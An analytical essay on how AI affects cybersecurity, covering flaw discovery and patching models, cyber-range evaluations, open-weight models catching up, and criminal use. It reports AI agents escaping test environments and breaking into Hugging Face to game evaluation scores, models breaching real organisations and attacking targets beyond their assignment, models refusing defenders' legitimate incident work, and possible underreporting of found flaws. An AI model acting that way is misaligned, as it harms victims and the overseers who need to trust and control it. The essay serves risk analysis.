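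This advantage requires the defender to have tools as good as the attacker's. If the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender finds only 10, the attacker can use 45, compared with 25 if the defender had also found 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences. Anthropic's restricted programme gives some defenders a head start. About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

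Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Radware's *The Exploitable Gap* reports that Hugging Face's defenders asked Claude models to help investigate the July attack on the company, but the models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

The formula also assumes that the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only a share r of the flaws it finds, and both sides find the same number A, the attacker can use A × (1 − rA/N) flaws. If r is below one half, equal progress in searching always helps the attacker, because this number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, as in the last column of the table.

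Actual fix rates fall on both sides of that line. In the programmes described earlier, maintainers had fixed at most about a quarter of the bulk reports, but more than half of the curated ones. A fix also protects only the systems where someone has installed it. The same improvement in models could therefore help the makers of a browser that updates itself and hurt a clinic that relies on software maintained by volunteers.

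Some people who find flaws don't want them fixed. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models countries that can either report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for attacks. In this model, at least one country always has an incentive to act aggressively instead of securing its own systems. Some research that looks defensive may in practice help attackers.

Two newer models treat flaws as a queue awaiting repair. In one example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected attack surface was almost twice as large when only attackers used AI as when nobody did. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that speeding up attackers and defenders by the same factor doesn't necessarily preserve the balance between them, because the slower of discovery and patching limits the defender. In its example, AI sped up patching, so discovery became the slower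 step, and the number of exploits grew without bound. Evidence on open-source projects suggests that repair is their slower step, so faster discovery alone would probably help them little.

Finally, N has to stay fixed. It grows when new code adds flaws or when a stronger model can find harder ones. Suppose both sides have found all 100 flaws that current models can find, and the defender has fixed them. If the next model can find 1,000 flaws in the same program, and each side quickly finds 100 of them, the attacker goes from no usable flaws to about 90. Progress toward Garfinkel and Dafoe's long run would start over with every large jump in ability, until the jumps stop revealing many new flaws.

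*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. It predicts that AI discovery of zero-days will eventually favour defenders, after a difficult 2026 and 2027, when patches will reach users too slowly. But it argues that turning a flaw into an exploit mostly favours attackers. That seems right, since an attacker can do little without an exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without building one.

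### How far models get into a network

A real attack usually continues after the first exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete a whole attack by running them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed about 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In AISI's later comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

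Another range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in spring 2026, but AISI found that the model got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the attempt did not really test its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they measure the chance of breaking the barriers in the calculation above but not the chance of detection. A model that finishes a range could probably do serious damage in a badly protected network, but the result doesn't show how it would do against a company that watches its systems closely.

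Models have improved quickly since then. Irregular, a company that tests models' attacking abilities, worked with OpenAI on an evaluation based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model can qualify for this rating by independently finding and exploiting zero-days in well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal.

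### How soon anyone can download the same ability

A criminal can't sign up for most of these restricted models, so it matters how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On the ranges, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, the gap was mostly six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a gap of about four months in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

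The next version came even closer to the restricted models. Lbath and colleagues report Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a benchmark of browser engine flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. With that many attempts, the difference could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

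This is one benchmark, and a model that matches another at building browser exploits may not match it at moving through a network. Other open-weight models are also much further behind. According to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome, in 41 attempts at building an exploit. The most capable models gained full control in about 20 of 41.

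Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It held the model's files back for two weeks while it tested its safeguards, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. It then released the files under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the measurement described earlier, silent updates took about twice as long as this delay to reach half of the vulnerable machines, so few defenders could have done much with the two weeks.

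Safeguards on open-weight models offer little lasting protection because users can often remove them. In AISI's tests, the safeguards were barely a hindrance. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek made less progress, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

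If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, one would match Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps, so a match could take longer. Defenders would still be unwise to plan on more than a year.

### What criminals and governments have done

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. It relied on a logic flaw, a mistaken assumption about trust that the developers had written into the program.

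The attackers may never have used the exploit successfully. It worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google told the tool's makers, who released a fix. Google thinks that finding the exploit may have prevented the attack. Mistakes by the criminals probably also interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw as well as to write the exploit, because the script had textbook-like explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

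Google also describes groups linked to China and North Korea that use models to study vulnerabilities. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. This kind of work threatens organisations that haven't installed existing fixes at least as much as those that keep their software well maintained.

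These cases show that attackers use the tools, but they don't show how much damage the tools add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, but that its effect on how often they happen is unknown. Better detection could explain some of the recorded increase. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. One reason may be that criminals can still make money with stolen passwords and old flaws, and have little need for zero-days.

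### Agents that attacked without permission

The clearest case of AI agents completing an attack without human direction was an accident during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they left their test environment and broke into several outside systems over days to weeks. Lbath and colleagues report that Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently confirmed this.

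METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

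The agents' actions were harmful, but METR's findings don't suggest that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. They seemed to attack it mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. An agent that breaks into a company to get a better score is still dangerous, and the victim has to make the same repairs as after a malicious attack. But the agent may stop once it has what it needs for the test, while a malicious model would have reason to stay hidden and keep its access.

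Other developers have reported similar events. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A model in such a test may break into a real company because it mistakes the company for part of the exercise. Lbath and colleagues also cite a case involving a Meta model, and an AISI incident report in which agents left their test environment.

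Controlled tests can measure how often agents go beyond their instructions. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others rely on. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI's protective filters for cyber requests were off, so the rate may be lower for ordinary users. Astra may be more willing than Sol to ignore limits, or it may be better at completing attacks that Sol would also have tried. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

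None of these incidents shows that a model had a malicious aim. Better evidence would be a model that kept pursuing harmful access in several unrelated settings after the task had stopped rewarding it, and hid this from the people in charge. But a model with such aims would need much the same abilities as the July agents, which left their environment, found flaws and worked together. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify them.

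### Lists of unfixed flaws

An attacker who steals a list of unfixed flaws doesn't need to search for them. In the calculation above, p rises from 5% to nearly 100% for every flaw on the list. If the list includes one usable flaw in each of the clinic's barriers, the attacker can get through all three barriers, however few other flaws remain.

AI testing makes lists of unpatched flaws much longer. Anthropic alone holds the details of thousands of flaws that have no known patch. The hashes it publishes don't help an attacker, but the full reports also pass through reviewing firms and maintainers' inboxes, and every copy has to be protected. Testers could limit what a single break-in exposes by storing each project's reports separately and releasing them only to the people who need them. A stolen list becomes less useful to an attacker as users install the fixes, which is another reason to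 repair confirmed flaws quickly.

The organisation's own list may also be incomplete, since a testing model might not report everything it finds.
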